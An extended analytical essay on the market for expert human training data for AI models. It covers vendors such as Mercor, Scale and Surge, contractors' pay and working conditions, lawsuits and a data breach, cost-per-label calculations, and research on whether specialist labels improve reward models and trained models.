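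Foody's announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), claims that more than five million experts in Mercor's network are "getting paid to train frontier AI models". The number comes only from Mercor, and the company's accounts make it hard to believe. Dividing the $409 million among five million people would give each about $82 for half a year. Mercor has also said that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, and the Journal reports that it hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025. Dividing the same money among 30,000 people gives each about $525 a week, which is plausible for part-time specialists. The five million may include everyone who has ever applied. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants, so five million applications would yield 50,000 to 100,000 workers.

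### How the other networks differ

Scale AI is older than Mercor and grew during the generalist period. It runs two platforms for contractors, Outlier and Remotasks, and claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, including both ordinary graduates and people with doctorates. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Customers then reportedly stopped working with Scale, and SiliconANGLE suggests that some of their business went to Mercor.

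A developer that orders thousands of problems in tax law reveals that its model is weak at tax law, and the rubrics show what it considers a good answer. Scale's other customers had reason to worry about Meta, a competitor, owning nearly half of the company that held this information. Scale later sued Mercor, alleging that a former employee who moved there had taken more than 100 confidential documents about Scale's customers and strategy.

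Surge AI advertises that its experts include lawyers who have argued before the United States Supreme Court, senior McKinsey consultants and musicians with platinum records. These examples reveal little about the typical worker on DataAnnotation, the platform Surge runs for contractors. Surge also handles work that depends less on credentials, such as the instruction-following rubrics that Meta bought for *AdvancedIF*.

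Handshake had a ready supply of recruits, since students and graduates had been using its site for more than a decade before it began selling training data. The Information reports that Handshake's annualised gross revenue from training data grew from between $5 million and $10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year. The figures come from two people familiar with the company's finances rather than from its advertising, but they are weaker evidence than Mercor's documents.

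Turing, like Mercor, started in the remote hiring of software engineers, so programming is a natural speciality for it. micro1's method is closer to Mercor's current one, since it developed an AI interviewer for recruiting before it began supplying training data. These companies therefore differ mainly in how they find people and whom they already know. Workers' descriptions of the projects are much more alike.

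### How working conditions affect the labels

Nearly all the workers 凤凰网 interviewed said projects became more demanding as they went on, while time limits and pay shrank. Katya's third project at Mercor was almost the same as her first, except that she also had to write problems that the model failed. She had the same time for each task and earned $8 an hour less.

Mercor states that it fixes each contractor's rate for the length of a project, but a contractor's pay can still fall if the project ends and a similar one begins at a lower rate. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that Mercor ended a large project for Meta in November 2025. Contractors who lost their places said they then received offers of similar work for less money.

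Shorter time limits can make labels less accurate by making careful people less careful. A physician who is right 90% of the time when careful, and who guesses otherwise, would see her overall accuracy fall from 86% to 74% if she had time to label only six items in ten carefully instead of nine.

The time limits also distort the vendor's records. Chris, a television writer, saw colleagues post on Slack that a hard task had run over the limit, and the next day they were gone. He began switching off Insightful while he read the instructions, and he kept working unpaid after his time ran out. Mercor forbids untracked work. But if a task takes five hours and the contractor records three and a half, the limit looks reasonable in the log, and managers have a reason to reduce it again.

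Irregular work adds to the pressure. During a pause, Mercor sets everyone's weekly limit to zero hours without saying how long the pause will last. Mimi, a screenwriter, heard for five weeks that her project was about to resume. When Katya's second project had work, a manager would announce it on Slack half an hour ahead, and everyone rushed to claim tasks until none were left. This favors the fastest available workers, who may not be the most knowledgeable.

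Victoria, a communications specialist who spoke to Bianet under a false name, described the same thing on a project for another leading developer. The client cut the time for each task, and workers were no longer paid for tasks that ran over. The workforce tripled. Victoria had been billing 20 hours a week, but in her last two weeks she billed three hours in total. She spent much of her time refreshing the page, and left to look for steadier work. People with good alternatives are the most likely to leave, and they may also be the specialists a developer most wants to keep.

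Higher pay does not bring more stable work. Deniz, a consultant for the Russian technology company Yandex, earned much less than Mercor's specialists do but worked on one project for two years with team leaders he trusted. He and 29 colleagues then learned by email, without warning, that the project had ended.

Time pressure also makes chatbots tempting. The retail specialist who used ChatGPT to write her stumpers switched off Insightful first. A contractor can also use a chatbot on a phone, which Insightful does not monitor. Mercor told the Journal that it had caught some contractors using AI, and its rules allow it to withhold their pay after a human review. Staff at data companies told 凤凰网 that removing AI-generated material is a constant struggle. There are no figures on how common AI use is among specialists, and the 2023 Prolific estimate of about a third came from generalists writing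 short summaries.

A reference answer from a chatbot defeats the purpose of the developer's purchase, since training against it may reward the model for copying another model's mistakes. Researchers also warn of model collapse, a gradual loss of quality when models train on other models' output.

Secrecy also makes good judgement harder. Projects have code names, and workers know the customer only as "the client". Under one Mercor agreement, workers can say little more than that they offer their expertise to a leading AI laboratory. On public forums they disguise even the code names, referring to a project called Raven as Poe. Ernest, a former online tutor, marks the exact moments when people in recordings start and stop speaking, and can only guess that this will help a chatbot converse naturally.

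Many judgements require an explanation of what the labels are for, though precise timings may not. A lawyer rating a reply about eviction would want to know whether the reader is a tenant or another lawyer, since the right amount of detail differs. A worker who doesn't know a label's purpose can't clearly answer Coyne's question of what it is meant to represent. Victoria said that her team leaders rarely answered questions about changing guidelines, and some put "No DMs!" on their profiles.

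Developers have reason to be secretive, since competitors could learn from the tasks. They could still tell workers who the intended users are without naming the company, as some briefings may already do. Mercor says it needs tracking software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating. Its rule that contractors must be paid for even poor work should reduce the temptation to rush, though those who fear losing the project may still do so.

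These accounts come from several dozen people in a workforce of tens of thousands, and none of them measures how many labels were wrong. Some workers are more positive. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who lost his job in 2024, told the Journal that he spends 20 to 30 hours a week criticising AI-written news articles, and that the work has improved his own writing. Sara Kubik, a lawyer with her own practice, finds the work rewarding and supplements her income with it in slow months.

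Foody has said that some of Mercor's contractors still have day jobs in their professions. According to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, he claims that Mercor tells contractors not to upload documents from their workplaces, but concedes that some may do so anyway. A developer could then unknowingly train a model on a law firm's or bank's confidential files.

### Contractors or employees

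The unpaid waiting is legal only if the workers are independent contractors. In the United States, employers generally must pay employees a minimum wage and overtime and contribute to payroll taxes, but they have none of these obligations for contractors. Courts determine a worker's status by looking at the working relationship, especially how much control the company has over the work, so calling someone a contractor in an agreement does not settle the matter.

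Mercor's rules can be used to argue both for and against classifying its contractors as employees. Most contractors choose when to work, and they may take on several projects or turn down an offer. But Mercor sets their pay rate and maximum hours, takes screenshots of their computers, and treats its decision to remove someone from a project as final.

Plaintiffs brought three class actions against Mercor over this question in the seven months before April 2026, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, which cites New York Magazine. Surge faces similar claims, including wage theft. In April 2026, Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims about misclassification, unpaid waiting time, screen monitoring and the psychological harm of reviewing disturbing material, without a court ruling on them.

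Morse (2026), in *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*, reported another proposed class action that July in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs say an AI training company classed thousands of college students and others as contractors while controlling their assignments, pay and methods. If courts accept such claims, networks may have to pay workers for some of the time they now spend waiting, which would raise the price of labels or reduce the networks' margins.

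### The breach at Mercor

The monitoring meant to protect developers also creates a large store of sensitive files. In late March 2026, Mercor disclosed that hackers had reached it through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. This was a supply-chain attack, in which hackers tamper with software that many companies rely on. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* links the attack on LiteLLM to a group called TeamPCP. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed responsibility for the theft and published samples, including material about Mercor's Slack messages and two videos that appeared to show its AI systems talking to contractors.

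Mercor said that the attack had affected thousands of companies, that the company had acted promptly to contain it, and that outside specialists were investigating. Its spokesperson would not say whether the hackers had taken or misused customers' or contractors' data.

By 23 April, contractors and others had filed at least seven class actions against Mercor, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. They also accuse Mercor of sharing its monitoring data with clients, using interviews to train AI models, and training clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor said it "strongly" disputes these "speculative claims" and complies with the law.

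Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. Other developers reportedly reviewed their relationships with it too, which is understandable when one vendor holds the instructions and rubrics of several competitors. Customers had left Scale over a rival's ownership of it, but a theft could expose the same information to everyone.

Meta had not resumed work by July, but Mercor kept growing. Bianet puts Mercor's annualised gross revenue at $760 million in February, the month before the breach, and at roughly $2 billion in June. Mercor told investors that summer that its customers still included OpenAI and Anthropic.

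## What one usable expert label costs

By June 2026, developers were paying Mercor at a rate of about $2 billion a year. The hourly rates in job adverts are a poor guide to what each label costs. A lawyer might see a listing at $400 an hour and then join a project that pays Mercor's average of about $110. If her tasks take five hours and she can record only three and a half, she earns $77 for each hour she works. The developer pays about $165 for each hour she records, because Mercor keeps roughly a third of the price.

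### Advertised pay and real pay

*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) gave a median of $50 an hour in early December 2026 across 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms, with a typical range of $35 to $150. Mercor's generalist job, at $50 to $60, is therefore near the middle of the market. PYMNTS mentions offers of up to $120 for software engineers, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $400 for civil rights attorneys. Surge AI has advertised work for venture capital partners at up to $1,000, according to Al Bayan.

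Only a few openings pay the highest rates. Dagens PS reports that Mercor usually pays lawyers $60 to $150, and an Italian lawyer who works through Mercor said his legal assignments start at about $80. The $400 offer is nearly three times the top of Mercor's usual range.

Mercor put its average pay at about $105 an hour in September 2026. *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives $110 for October, Mercor's website gives $111, and Foody has said about $125. An average over job listings would differ from an average over paid hours, so these differences are not evidence that pay rose during the autumn.

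A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a high income. Mercor pays its roughly 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That is about $930 a week each, or about nine hours' work at $105 an hour. The generalist job is for 10 to 20 hours a week. Some contractors surely choose to work less, but the shortfall also fits the pauses and sudden endings that Katya and others described. EconoTimes mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor, with years of experience in data work, earned in a week.

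Unpaid time lowers real earnings further. One worker wrote on the review site Trustpilot that a company had closed their account over cheating accusations, which the worker denied, and left $3,000 of work unpaid. Dagens PS relays such complaints from Fast Company, but they don't show how common the problem is.

### How far pay has risen since 2023

Public figures rarely cover the same work from year to year, so estimates of the rise in pay compare unlike jobs. According to Fortune (2025), when Mercor started in 2023, its first client paid $500 a week for a software developer, who received roughly 70% of that. For a 40-hour week, that is less than $9 an hour. Ads for AI training work now offer software engineers up to $120 an hour, but Mercor's early recruits were overseas engineers doing ordinary programming, so much of the gap reflects differences in country and job.

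Pay for general work is a closer comparison. Surge paid around $30 an hour, more than Scale did, when rating chatbot replies was the industry's main work, according to The Verge's *Feeding the machine*. Mercor's $50 to $60 is roughly 1.7 to 2 times that, although Mercor also asks for more education.

At first, the shift to specialists mostly changed who did the work. Fortune (August 2024) reported that companies were hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists to label data, which William Falcon, chief executive of the AI company Lightning AI, called "a crazy use of legal hours". Rates then seem to have risen among specialists. In an older listing, *Expert Model Trainer*, Mercor offered $50 to $140 to people with credentials such as medical degrees and doctorates. It now advertises $110 to $250 for physicians. The older range covered every field, so part of this rise may come from comparing physicians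 with specialists in general.

### From an hour's pay to an accepted item

Developers need items that pass review, and many attempts fail. The price of one accepted item is

$$\text{price} = \frac{\dfrac{w \times h}{a} + v}{s}$$

Here *w* is the hourly pay, *h* is the hours per attempt, *a* is the share of attempts that reviewers accept, *v* is the review cost per accepted item, and *s* is the share of the price that reaches contractors, including the reviewers.

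Suppose a tax adviser earns $100 an hour and needs five hours to write a problem with its rubric, so each attempt costs $500. If reviewers accept 40% of her problems, each accepted problem takes an average of two and a half attempts and costs $1,250 to write. Review adds $150, for a total of $1,400. If contractors receive two-thirds of the price, the developer pays $2,100. If reviewers accept only 20%, she needs five attempts and the price rises to $3,975.

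| Item | Hourly pay | Time per attempt | Accepted | Review per accepted item | Price to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert problem | $100 | 5 hours | 40% | $150 | $2,100 |
| Half as many accepted | $100 | 5 hours | 20% | $150 | $3,975 |
| Twice as long to write | $100 | 10 hours | 40% | $150 | $3,975 |
| Expert at $400 an hour | $400 | 5 hours | 40% | $150 | $7,725 |
| Lay comparison | $20 | 6 minutes | 80% | $0.50 | $4.50 |

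The lay comparison uses an hourly rate from the $12 to $25 that simple tasks pay, and the other numbers in that row are assumptions. One expert problem costs as much as about 470 such comparisons. For the same money, a developer could put 93 questions to five people each and take the majority answer. Neither option would catch a tax error that laypeople all miss, and a comparison can't be reused on new answers as a rubric can. Price alone is therefore not enough to tell which is the better purchase.

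Rejection also raises the cost of review. If reviewing an attempt costs $60 whether or not it is accepted, review costs $150 per accepted item at a 40% acceptance rate but $300 at 20%. The price at 20% would then be $4,200 instead of $3,975.

The formula also assumes that the network pays for rejected work, as Mercor does on hourly contracts. On a fixed-sum contract that pays only for approved items, the specialist bears the loss. If the adviser received $500 for each accepted problem and 40% of her problems were still accepted, she would earn $40 an hour. The developer would pay only $975 for each one, but this price would last only until she found better work elsewhere.

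Few developers or vendors publish prices per item, but 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports some from China. It gives quotes of up to 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of how somebody used an application, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a record of a work task with every step included. The higher price is similar in scale to the tax problem's $2,100. The products differ, though, because an application company can collect records of its users without paying anyone to attempt a problem several times.

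### Why the price rises as models improve

As models improve, fewer people can find their mistakes. Foody claims that developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. He has an interest in making experts sound scarce, but Mercor has to compete with what they earn elsewhere. A physician who has worked with Mercor for a year told Fast Company that its hourly pay matches his pay as a doctor. The scarcest experts aren't always those who earn the most elsewhere. Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* notes that Mercor pays poets $150 an hour, more than the $120 maximum in the software engineering listings.

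Jonathan Siddharth, chief executive of Turing, said in 2025 that some areas now required a team of experts instead of one. If three specialists each spent five hours on every attempt at the tax problem, with 40% accepted and $150 of review as before, the price would rise from $2,100 to $5,850.

Each attempt also takes longer. Rubric writers told The Verge that it was not unusual to spend 10 hours or more refining a single rubric, which might contain over a dozen criteria. Vendors try to limit this by cutting the time allowed, as when the retail specialist's limit fell from eight hours to three and a half. At $100 an hour, that cut would save nothing if the share of accepted tasks fell from 40% to 17.5%, because each accepted task would still cost $2,000 in pay.

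Model improvement raises the price of stumpers fastest. Suppose 80% of an expert's problems are sound, reviewers catch all the faulty ones, and the developer accepts a sound problem only if its model fails it. The pay behind each accepted problem then doubles every time the model's failure rate halves. The developer accepts 40% of the expert's problems if the model solves half of the sound ones, 20% if it solves three-quarters, and 8% if it solves 90%. At 8%, the tax problem costs $9,600.

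Experts can't easily avoid wasted work by choosing harder problems. ChatGPT solved problems that the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk had expected to be safe for two years. If a problem takes five hours to write and the model solves it, the expert loses all five hours.

The adviser could reduce this loss by testing ideas before finishing them. Suppose she spends one hour on a rough version of each problem, tries it on the model, and spends four more hours finishing it only if the model fails. If one idea in five survives, she spends five hours on rough versions and four on finishing the good one. Nine hours' pay and $150 of review bring the price to $1,575, compared with $3,975 if she finishes every problem first. This works only when a rough version is enough to show whether the model will fail, and it doesn't reduce the loss from problems that reviewers reject at the end.

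### What the largest developers spend

In June 2025, Garrett Lord, chief executive of Handshake, estimated that each of the leading AI companies was spending around $1 billion a year on human data (Perrigo, 2025, *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry*). Lord sells that data, and he made the estimate while saying that demand for his services had tripled overnight.

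The vendor micro1 claims that AI developers together spend $10 billion to $15 billion on data and the human work that makes it useful. The Verge cited rough estimates from investors and people in the industry that developers spent over $10 billion on training data in 2025, with about five companies accounting for the vast majority. That would average close to $2 billion per company, about twice Lord's figure, but The Verge also warned that there were no good statistics.

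Vendors' sales offer a check. Mercor's revenue for 2025 was about $361 million. Scale expected $2 billion that year, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Surge reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024. These total about $3.4 billion, or about $670 million each if five companies had bought all of it.

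The true figure could be higher, because this estimate leaves out smaller vendors and annotators whom developers hire directly, as xAI does. It could also be lower, because Scale sells to governments and other businesses, and vendors sometimes buy from one another. In early 2024, for example, Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. In such a deal, both companies can count the same developer's money as revenue. Lord's $1 billion seems plausible for the largest buyers in 2025. The $10 billion total would require developers to spend a great deal outside the three vendors, perhaps including on licences for existing text.

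OpenAI's own forecast was lower. It expected to spend $500 million on acquiring training data for the year and expected that cost to fall, according to internal documents described in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. This figure may not cover the same spending as Lord's, since a company could record payments to annotators under research.

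Sales in 2026 suggest that $1 billion is now too low for the biggest buyers. Foundation-model makers paid Mercor about $559 million in the first half of the year. Sacra estimates that annualised gross revenue reached $3 billion at Mercor by the end of October and $1 billion at micro1 that month. Handshake's training data business had grown to an annualised rate of nearly $1 billion. If all three relied on foundation-model makers as heavily as Mercor did, and those sales went to five developers, each developer would be paying them about $900 million a year, not counting purchases from Surge, Scale or Turing. All three revenue figures are annualised, and two are Sacra's estimates.

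Chinese developers appear to spend much less with American vendors. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Forbes figure of about $500 million a year for the six largest Chinese developers combined, or about $83 million each on average. This excludes whatever they buy from Chinese suppliers.

Another way to check these totals is to start from the price of one item. At $2,100 each, $1 billion buys about 476,000 accepted problems, which take almost six million hours to write. About 12,700 specialists working nine hours a week could do that in a year, and networks with tens of thousands of contractors can supply that many. People in the data industry told The Verge that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a training run. At the same price, 100,000 rubrics would cost $210 million, so a few such runs would use up most of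 a $1 billion budget.

In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue goes much further and expects developers to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030, including licences for private collections. If they spent half of that on problems like the tax adviser's at today's price, they would need about 150,000 specialists working full time to write them.

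## Whether expert labels are worth their price

A developer that pays $2,100 for one tax problem expects a model trained on it to improve by more than the same money would have bought elsewhere. That expectation combines four premises:

1. On hard tasks, experts' labels are more accurate than those of cheaper annotators.
2. The extra accuracy carries over into the trained model.
3. No cheaper source gives the same gain.
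4. The gain is worth more than the labels cost.

All four conditions have to hold for the same task. A physician may judge medical answers far better than a layperson, but her labels are still a waste of money if the model already answers the questions correctly or a program could check the answers.

### Accuracy on hard tasks

The claim that experts are more accurate has the best support. GPQA's specialists far outscored skilled outsiders, and professional translators noticed errors that crowdworkers missed. However, small groups of laypeople matched the experts on tasks that required care but no special knowledge.

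High pay alone doesn't ensure accurate labels. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of models that judge answers about images, researchers paid experts $250 an hour through Surge AI but still struggled to get them to agree on which answers were correct or better. Telling the experts to concentrate on major errors and omissions was a key improvement. Three experts judged each example, so if each judgement took six minutes, the pay for one example would be $75.

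### From the label to the trained model

Better labels do not always make a better model. Training pools thousands of judgements, so it can average out errors, as it seems to have done with Anthropic's noisy comparisons in 2022. The effect of better labels is also hard to observe. Liu and colleagues call a model's later performance an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for any one annotator's effort. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) add in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that developers mix human and AI-made data from many sources, so they cannot trace a model's performance back to one annotator.

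A developer can test a whole batch of labels by training a model with and without it. In a fair public test, experts and generalists would label the same items, and researchers would train a copy of the same model on each set of labels and compare the copies on independent questions.

Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, came close to this design with 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers, students, a language model and one expert labelled the same sentences. In the easier task, they recorded which aspects a sentence mentioned, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the aspect. The researchers trained several models on each set of labels and tested them on 924 other sentences labelled by two experienced annotators.

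On the easier task, the source of the labels made little difference. A version of Meta's Llama scored 86.4 out of 100 after training on the expert's labels and between 84.9 and 85.7 after training on the others. On the harder task, it scored 71.5 with the expert's labels, 69.3 with the students', 66.2 with the language model's and 65.5 with the crowdworkers'.

Better labels therefore produced a better model on the harder task. But the expert was a doctoral student with experience in this kind of labelling, not in restaurants, so annotation skill explains the gain better than subject knowledge. The expert also began with existing labels and changed or removed only about 7% of them. The crowdworkers often disagreed about the exact words to label, so their set had fewer labels and their models had less to learn from. Two students misread the instructions and marked aspects as neutral when a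 sentence never mentioned them. The researchers left these mistakes in, and the students' data still did about as well as anyone's on the easier task.

### NVIDIA's comparisons by specialists

The chip company NVIDIA has released a much larger set of specialist judgements, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), with just over 40,000 preference comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Scale AI supplied general annotators, science annotators with relevant degrees and programming annotators with work experience in software. Another vendor, Translated, supplied fluent speakers of 13 languages. Three to five people judged each pair of answers without AI tools. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most closely and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely.

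They then trained reward models from the same starting model on different parts of the data, and measured how often each one preferred the better answer on two tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. In some RM-Bench pairs, the wrong answer differs from the right one by as little as a word. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Comparisons used | Number collected | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
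|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All four | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |

A reward model trained on the science pool's comparisons was about as good as one trained on the general pool's, with roughly a quarter as many judgements. Each specialist comparison may therefore have been as useful as several general ones. But the two pools judged different questions, and extra comparisons usually help less and less, so 4,918 general comparisons might have done nearly as well. Adding the science and code comparisons to the general ones raised the scores by 2.8 and 4.0 points, but it also added almost 14,000 comparisons. Both pools would have to judge the same questions to separate the effect of expertise from that of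 more data.

Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on the programmers' labels chose the better program just 54.8% of the time in JudgeBench's coding section, compared with 59.5% for one trained on the general comparisons. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because their instructions asked programmers to value readable comments and good style as well as correctness, while the tests counted only correctness. The programmers may have judged accurately even though the reward model scored poorly.

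Credentials didn't prevent a bias towards longer answers either. The reward model trained on the general, science and code comparisons chose a short correct answer over a short wrong one 84.6% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the rate fell to 59.8%. The multilingual reward model's rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

In the last step, training Llama 3.3 against the reward model built from the three English pools raised its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0. Training it against an older NVIDIA reward model raised the score to 80.7. The multilingual reward model raised it only to 69.8, although it had beaten the older one by almost 12 points on RM-Bench. The runs used different training prompts, so the comparison isn't clean, but it shows that a reward model's higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better language model.

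### How much random error costs

Reward models seem to tolerate a lot of random error in their labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which 33.6% of 300,000 simulated comparisons differed from an error-free judge's choices. The results followed the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though slightly less closely. The researchers suspect that noisy labels need larger samples before the errors average out.

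The simulated judges followed the formula that reward models assume, so they erred often on close calls and rarely on clear ones, but were always more likely to pick the better answer. Laypeople may instead prefer a polished wrong answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about the errors that experts are supposed to prevent.

A rough calculation shows what accuracy is worth when errors are random. If each judge is wrong with probability *e*, which must be below one half, the number of votes needed to reach a given reliability is proportional to

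$$\frac{e(1-e)}{(1-2e)^2}$$

Suppose laypeople are wrong on 40% of comparisons and experts on 20%. The formula gives 6 for laypeople and 0.44 for experts, so one expert vote is worth about 13 lay votes. If both take the same time and laypeople cost $20 an hour, an expert is the better purchase at $100 an hour, which is five times the cost, but not at $400, which is twenty times the cost.

Some evidence suggests that noise does more damage. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) studies software agents that learn from comparisons of their behaviour. With error rates between zero and 20%, some established methods performed up to 73% worse on particular datasets. The paper proposes a rival to those methods, and language models may tolerate errors better than these agents do.

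Real datasets also vary widely in noise. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program that flagged 39% of the labels in Anthropic's 2022 data as suspicious, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA set. These figures aren't true error rates, because such a program also flags honest disagreement. HelpSteer's annotators had to pass a training course and trial assignments, and people reviewed their work afterwards, so its lower rate may be due more to quality control than to credentials.

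### Easy questions as a substitute for hard ones

The most direct challenge to buying expert labels comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They trained models on easy questions, tested them on hard ones and measured how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data supplied:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score after easy data} - \text{score with no data}}{\text{score after hard data} - \text{score with no data}}$$

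Suppose a model answers 50% of a set of hard questions correctly with no training examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones. The easy examples then produce 80% of the gain that the hard ones do.

The questions came from school and college science, general-knowledge trivia and primary-school mathematics. Hase and colleagues defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. With the largest Llama 2 model, easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gain from hard data. In some runs the prompt contained only ten examples, and high-school examples helped the model with college questions as much as college examples did.

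Easy data can even work better than hard data. When the researchers assumed that a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one, the larger set of easy labels usually gave higher scores on hard questions. Easy labels also gave higher scores on the science questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Such error rates are realistic, since GPQA's specialists got about a third of their questions wrong. Hard labels can also cost much more than twice as much as easy ones.

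The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the questions grew. For college science questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gain and third-grade examples 57%.

Hase and colleagues think the examples drew out knowledge that the models had already acquired from bulk text. They do not claim to have taught the models new skills, and ten school questions could not teach college physics. Easy data should therefore work where the knowledge is widely published, as in standard science, and fail where it is not. Simple questions will not teach a model how a particular regulator treats an unusual filing, for example. The tests also had fixed answers, so the results are weak evidence about tasks such as writing a legal memo, and some test questions may have been in the models' original training text.

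Developers have since spent much more on hard problems. This doesn't contradict the experiment, because a stumper is by definition a task for which the model's existing knowledge wasn't enough. Researchers have also looked for ways to get more from a few expert hours. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses language models to label everything and experts to review only the cases on which the models disagree. The experts' feedback then improves the models' written instructions. The method's weakness is that experts never see the mistakes that all the models make.

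### Programs that check answers

Verifiers work best on competition programming and on mathematics with a single final answer. They cost almost nothing per attempt and ignore polish.

Automated checks work only where someone can write a program to verify the answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose creativity and pace a program cannot verify. Other tasks can be checked only in part. A program can test whether software runs but not whether a colleague could maintain it, and it can confirm a final number but not the reasoning behind it.

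Verifiers also change the work experts do more than they remove the need for experts. Somebody has to write the tests, and SWE-bench Verified showed that tests can be wrong.

### Models that judge answers

AI feedback, which replaces the human judge with a language model, is far cheaper for simple work. In the restaurant study, Donhauser and colleagues put the cost per sentence at a quarter of a US cent for a model running on their own machines, compared with 41 pence for three crowdworkers. On the harder task, training on the model's labels also produced better models than training on the crowdworkers' labels in every comparison. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), automatic judges already beat non-expert raters in many cases, and only the best human annotations can still improve them.

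Specialist work is harder to replace with models. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) found that leading models fell short of human experts on five datasets from three specialist fields. Asking a model to reason step by step, or taking the most common of several answers, helped little and sometimes made the results worse. Models have improved greatly since August 2025, so the gap may now be smaller.

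Human labels can still be better value than AI labels, even when they come from generalists. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a model on NVIDIA's earlier HelpSteer2 data, which has 9,125 comparisons by carefully checked human annotators, and another copy on Skywork-Preference, which combines human and AI labels. The first scored 77.3% on RM-Bench and the second 73.6%. AI judges tend to rate their own answers and those of similar models more highly. OpenAI's commercial terms also restrict some uses of data that its models have labelled.

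### Generalists who take more care

Developers can also get more from generalists without hiring anyone new. Liu, Cai and colleagues propose mixing "golden questions", whose answers the developer already knows, into the work and paying a bonus to annotators who do well on them. The questions should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary work, so that annotators can't spot them. In experiments on Prolific, golden questions revealed people's behaviour better than standard attention checks.

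Other methods change the training instead. *REALM* treats each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess, and learns from the data how much to trust each annotator. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses agreement among annotators as a sign of how strongly people prefer an answer. On comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, it matched ordinary training while using about 30% fewer pairs.

These methods deal well with carelessness but not with shared mistakes. When laypeople all choose the same tempting wrong answer, *REALM* rates them as reliable and *ResponseRank* infers a strong preference.

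Users are an even cheaper source of labels. ChatGPT sometimes shows two replies and asks the user to pick one, and *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) argues that people are the best judges of answers to their own questions. To detect users who click at random, Cai and Li propose generating one reply with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's reply 70% of the time, a user who picks it 60% of the time is probably paying attention to about half the choices. The developer can then drop the careless users.

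Users' own ratings should work well for tone, or for whether an email sounds like its sender. They work less well when users ask a question because they don't know the answer. For example, a patient can say which explanation was clearer but can't tell which one gave the right dose.

### What developers' spending shows

Closed laboratories rarely publish how expert labels affect their models, so outsiders tend to infer the benefit from what the laboratories spend. Wang and colleagues, for example, argue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire specialists despite having the strongest models, which indicates that specialists' labels remain valuable.

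Vendors argue, according to Al Bayan, that developers have used up much of what public text can teach and now need professionals to find and correct models' mistakes. A law professor, for example, might review a model's memo as she would a junior lawyer's. Some vendors expect this to become a core part of office work, and Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, predicts that training AI will be among the most prestigious professions.

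Developers' spending is some evidence that expert labels are worth their price. Developers place large, repeated orders and keep spending more, which is stronger evidence than a single purchase would be. Unlike outsiders, they can also test a batch of labels by training with and without it. They do stop buying when they lose interest, as xAI did with most of its generalists.

But a developer may buy labels that it thinks will probably make no difference. Suppose it estimates that $500 million of expert data has a 10% chance of keeping it level with a rival, and that falling behind would cost $10 billion. The expected benefit is $1 billion, so buying makes sense. If the rival reasons the same way, both companies pay and neither gains an advantage.

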